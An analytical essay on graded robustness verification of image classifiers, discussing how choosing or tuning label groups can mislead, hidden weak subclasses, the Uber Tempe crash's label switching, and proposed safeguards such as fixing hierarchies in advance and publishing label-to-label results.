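An analyst can choose groups for good reasons and still get a misleading verdict, especially if they choose them after seeing the results. Marzari and colleagues defend using expert judgment to choose groups as a normal part of verification when it rests on domain knowledge.

Ordinary verification involves choices too. Someone picks epsilon, and someone decides which advice an aircraft system must never give. But epsilon is a single number, and readers know that a larger value makes a stricter test. Label groups have no such scale. Two hierarchies with four groups each may allow quite different errors without either being stricter. Domain knowledge also doesn't stop an expert from adjusting the groups until the network passes.

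### Adjusting the groups after a failure

Merging two groups can turn an "unsafe" verdict into "abstract safe" but never the reverse, unless the merger puts all the labels in one group. Suppose a network has ten labels, each in its own group, and the verifier finds four photographs that can each receive one wrong label. If the analyst merges the groups of the right and wrong labels for each photograph, all four pass and at least six groups remain. The photographs would still pass if the analyst kept merging until only two groups were left. By comparison, if the analyst had split the labels into animals and vehicles beforehand, counting horses only as animals, four random errors would all stay within their groups only about 5% of the time.

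Merging groups stops working once the errors link all ten labels. Overlapping groups remove most of this limit. The analyst can add the exact set of labels that a failed photograph can receive as a new group, along with any overlaps that the closure operator needs. Adding groups never undoes an earlier pass, so the only photographs certain to fail are those that can receive every label. If an analyst listed all 45 pairs of labels as accepted groups, every photograph with a single possible wrong label would pass, whether the network mistook a dog for a cat or for a truck.

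Even if groups can't overlap, an expert has many groupings to choose from. Four labels can be partitioned in 15 ways, six in 203, ten in 115,975, and the 40 skin lesion labels in more than 10^35. Most of these groupings would look absurd to a reviewer, but a surprising number can be plausibly justified. For example, an expert could group birds with airplanes because both fly, frogs with ships because both are found on water, and deer with trucks because both are hazards on country roads.

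A proof that a network can label a picture only as frog or ship holds no matter when the analyst wrote down the group. But a pass obtained by tuning the group is not good evidence that the network's errors are harmless, or that it will do as well on new pictures. Nothing suggests that Marzari and colleagues tuned their hierarchy this way, though they don't report when they settled it.

Revising the groups can be justified, for example when a failure reveals two labels that fit the same photograph, such as "tusker" and "African elephant". The analyst should then test the revised groups on pictures that played no part in the revision. Anani and colleagues follow the same principle when they choose a pixel's group from one set of noisy copies and certify it with another.

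### A weak label inside a strong group

Even groups chosen in advance can hide a label on which the classifier does badly. In *No Subclass Left Behind* (2022, first released in 2020), Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues gave early measurements of this problem. They trained networks on coarse labels, then measured accuracy on the finer subclasses within each one.

| Task | Overall accuracy | Worst subclass | Worst subclass after retraining |
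|---|---|---|---|
| Land bird or water bird | 97.3% | 63.3% | 76.2% |
| Digit below 5, or 5 and above | 98.7% | 93.9% | 95.7% |
| Blond or not blond | 95.7% | 40.3% | 53.7% |

In the bird photographs, 95% of land birds appeared against land and 95% of water birds against water, so the network often misclassified birds shown against the opposite background. Only 6% of the blond faces were male, and the network did poorly on those.

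Their remedy needs no subclass labels. A program clusters the images in each coarse class, using the features the network has learned, and then trains a new network to do well on its worst cluster. The clusters also help reveal the problem, although they understate it. For birds, the ordinary network's accuracy on its worst cluster was 76.8%, well below its overall accuracy but above the 63.3% for the worst true subclass.

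Retraining didn't help separate malignant skin lesions from benign ones. The ordinary network gave a random malignant lesion a higher score than a random benign one 95.7% of the time. But 48% of the benign photographs contained a brightly colored patch, which made them easy to recognize. The figure fell to 87.5% when the comparison used only benign lesions that had no patch and had needed a biopsy to diagnose.

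A graded verdict can hide a classifier's weakness on particular labels. If the classifier mistakes one label for others outside its group, the verifier reports each error as unsafe, but an average over all the images may make these errors look rare. In the CIFAR-10 experiment with changes of up to two brightness steps, 45 of 50 photographs had an acceptable verdict at the coarsest level. A random sample of 50 has about five photographs of each label, so the five without an acceptable verdict could all have shown the same kind of object. If the errors stay inside the group, the verifier accepts them however often they happen.

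Cats are a likely example of both. In *GF-Score*, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) calculated a certified robustness score separately for each label, where earlier researchers had averaged it over all images. Cat was the weakest label in 76% of the 17 CIFAR-10 networks they tested, and networks with a higher overall score tended to have wider gaps between labels. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) identifies cat and deer as the labels most vulnerable to attack. Marzari and colleagues' hierarchy groups both as mammals. If attacks mostly turn cats into dogs, merging the mammals would make cat look safe even though it is one of the weakest labels.

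Reporting results by label is therefore an obvious precaution, but it needs many more images. If all five photographs of a label pass, the true failure rate for that label could still be as high as 45%, at the 95% confidence level. *meval* (2025), which presents software for analyzing medical classifiers by subgroup, warns that doing this rigorously is difficult.

Some weak groups have no label. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that clinically relevant failures don't always match the patient and image details developers have recorded. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) looked for such groups by clustering images automatically. In chest X-rays, they found subgroups with less than 60% accuracy, while most had around 90%. Sorting the same images by recorded details such as age and sex did not reveal the weak subgroups.

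Their most extreme result needs more careful interpretation. In one subgroup of 738 skin lesions, accuracy was 5%. Only 17 of these lesions were malignant, so the network must have classified at least 680 benign lesions as malignant. The clustering partly used the network's predictions, so the subgroup may be little more than a collection of lesions that the network classified as malignant. Such a collection would have low accuracy almost automatically, because malignant lesions are rare in this dataset.

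### When other software needs the exact label

A group may look harmless to the person who defines it even though another program treats the labels in it differently from one another. This happened with the labels of a self-driving test car, running software developed by Uber, that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on March 18, 2018. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed how the software had classified her as she pushed a bicycle across the road.

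| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
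| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal typical of its label. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions and treated the woman as a new object. It never labeled her a pedestrian, and it wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

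Suppose an analyst had grouped vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian and other as "obstacles" because a car must not hit any of them. Every label in the table belongs to that group, so a graded verdict would have accepted all the changes. The crash shows how a change of label can matter even when every label calls for caution. It isn't a test of graded verdicts, though, because the labels came mainly from lidar, which measures distance with lasers, and changed from one reading to the next without any attacker.

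It was also only one of several factors. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during tests, and its own software delayed braking for a second after detecting an emergency. The NTSB also criticized the company's safety culture.

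Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes. That removes one objection to the "obstacles" group without changing the classifier. Engineers could look for others by swapping labels within the group in recorded drives and checking whether the car's planned movements remain acceptable. This proposed test would catch dependencies that an expert might not think to list.

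### Different settings and different experts

Groups that suit one user may be dangerous for another. *Position* (2026), which argues that every dataset's "true" labels are human constructions, describes a well-known mushroom dataset based on a field guide. The dataset's compilers put mushrooms of unknown edibility in the poisonous class. This makes sense for someone deciding what to eat, since the advice is to avoid both kinds. But a researcher studying which features go with poison would learn partly from mushrooms that may be harmless.

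Marzari and colleagues suggest software that adapts the level of grouping to its setting, which could help a robot that moves between a warehouse and a street. But such software could also excuse failures by choosing a coarser level whenever the network performed badly. To prevent this, the rule for changing levels would have to be fixed in advance, and the verifier would have to check every level that the rule could select.

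Experts may also disagree within one setting. *Position* notes that radiologists differ in how they read the same scan, and that one radiologist may read it differently on another day. *A Survey on Knowledge Organization Systems of Research Fields* (2024) reports that when four experts checked the categories assigned to terms in a large medical vocabulary, reconciling their views was difficult and slow. These examples concern diagnosis and terminology, so they don't show how often experts would disagree about whether an error is tolerable.

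*Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) notes that cost-sensitive methods usually take the costs of errors as given, and instead derives a cost for each example from how much its annotators disagreed. That may suit ambiguous pictures, but annotators can disagree about what a picture shows without disagreeing about harm. For example, two dermatologists may be unsure whether a lesion is a melanoma and still agree that missing it would be dangerous.

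If experts disagree about the groups, a cautious rule is to keep two labels together only if every expert does. For example, one dermatologist might group congenital, dysplastic and common moles, and leave Miescher moles separate. Another might pair congenital with dysplastic moles and common with Miescher moles. Under the rule, only congenital and dysplastic moles stay together. If each expert puts every label in exactly one group, a photograph passes under the shared groups exactly when it passes under every expert's groups. One query can therefore replace several, although separate results would show how much the verdict depends on the choice of expert.

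### What has been tried

The obvious safeguards have very different amounts of experience behind them.

| Safeguard | Experience so far |
|---|---|
| Fix the groups before verification | a reasoned proposal |
| Record a reason for each group | partial: Gao and colleagues listed the effects of misread signs |
| Report every level | tried by Marzari and colleagues |
| State how much detail each level gives up | tried for street scenes and for ordinary uncertainty, but not for verified hierarchies |
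| Repeat with rival hierarchies | partial: Leino and Fredrikson compared several groupings, but trained a new network for each |
| Publish label-to-label results | tried with searches for errors, but not with proofs |

Fixing the groups in advance is the most direct defense against tuning, and it takes almost no effort. An analyst could publish a dated copy of the hierarchy before running the verifier. Outsiders could then see any later change, but they couldn't tell whether the analyst had run the verifier privately before publishing.

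When researchers record their reason for a group, readers can dispute it without guessing why the group exists. Marzari and colleagues give no reason for counting horses as terrain vehicles, even though doing so makes the coarsest level easier to pass. The compilers of the mushroom dataset did disclose their cautious choice, so later users can decide whether it suits them.

Reporting every level prevents an analyst from showing only the one that passes. Marzari and colleagues' table includes every level, but it gives only totals, so readers can't see which photographs moved from one verdict to another. It also doesn't show how vague the coarser verdicts are, which can be measured with the logarithmic measure that Anani and colleagues use for street scenes. On this measure, a correct group at the second CIFAR-10 level scores between 0.40 and 0.70 out of 1, and one at the coarsest level scores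 only 0.22 or 0.30. With changes of up to two brightness steps, the average score over all 50 photographs would be between 0.65 and 0.72 even if the network labeled every original photograph correctly, compared with 0.54 for exact labels alone.

Comparing results under rival hierarchies would show whether a good result depends on one convenient grouping. Leino and Fredrikson's comparison does not test this, because each of their networks was trained to satisfy its own groups. A fairer test would keep the network fixed, change only the groups, and include shuffled groups as a chance baseline.

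### Letting readers apply their own groups

Readers would depend less on the analyst's hierarchy if analysts published which labels can turn into which others. Kuriabov, Miller and Li (2026), in *Optimized Instance Alteration for Explaining and Assessing Robustness of Classifiers*, propose such a table, the tolerance-region confusion matrix. It counts the labels that a classifier can be made to give when images change within a set budget, whereas an ordinary confusion matrix counts how often the classifier gives each wrong label to unaltered images.

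For each image and each possible label, they search for an altered version of the image that receives that label. The entry C_ij is the number of images with true label i for which the search reaches label j. Dividing this entry by the number of images with true label i gives a share. In their toy example with four labels, the search could change 74% of the points with label 0 to label 1, 14% to label 2, and none to label 3. The shares in a row can add up to more than 100% because different altered versions of one image can receive different labels.

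They summarize the errors in one number,

γ_v = (1/KN) · Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} C_ij,

where K is the number of labels and N is the number of images. If every image can receive every wrong label, γ_v reaches its maximum of (K − 1)/K, or 0.9 for ten labels. The table gives the results for 100 handwritten digits.

| Classifier | Budget 120 | Budget 350 | Budget 700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.278 |
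| Decision tree | 0.045 | 0.073 | 0.098 |
| Random forest | 0.006 | 0.016 | 0.027 |
| Convolutional neural network | 0.280 | 0.737 | 0.900 |

At the largest budget, the search could make the neural network give almost any digit any label. Kuriabov and colleagues conclude that this network is clearly the least robust of the four classifiers, but they didn't test all four the same way. They could search the neural network directly. For the other three, they searched a substitute network trained to imitate the classifier, then checked whether the altered image also fooled the original. For those three, a failed search may only mean that the substitute was a poor guide to the original.

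The budget measures the size of a change and how scattered the altered pixels are, so redrawing one stroke uses less of it than changing isolated pixels across the image. Redrawing a stroke could turn a 4 into a real 9, so at a large budget some of the new labels may be correct.

The diagonal of the matrix is even less informative. It counts the images for which the true label is reachable, and any correctly classified image meets this condition without being changed. Kuriabov and colleagues describe the diagonal as a measure of robustness, but its scores were near 1 for all four classifiers at the two larger budgets, even for the neural network that could be pushed to almost any label. Counting the images for which *only* the true label is reachable would be more useful.

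A verifier could make the matrix more informative by trying to prove that each wrong label is unreachable. Each entry would then need three counts, for errors found, errors ruled out and queries left open. With ten labels, each photograph has nine wrong labels to check, so fifty photographs would need 450 queries for one perturbation size. At 100 seconds each, the queries would take at most 12.5 hours.

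Readers can't always calculate a graded verdict, even from a complete matrix. Suppose label 0 in the toy example shares a group with label 1. Errors that reach label 2 or 3 leave the group, so 14% of points are unsafe. If label 0 shares a group with label 3 instead, the errors outside the group reach label 1 for 74% of points and label 2 for 14%. Some points may be in both counts, so the unsafe share could be anywhere from 74% to 88%.

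Publishing the set of possible labels for each image would remove this uncertainty. Readers could apply any partition, overlapping groups or cost matrix to the same results without running the verifier again. If some queries remain unresolved, the analyst could publish two sets for each image, one with the labels the network is known to give and one with all the labels the verifier couldn't rule out. The image passes if the second set fits inside a reader's group and fails if the first set doesn't. Otherwise, the verdict is unknown.
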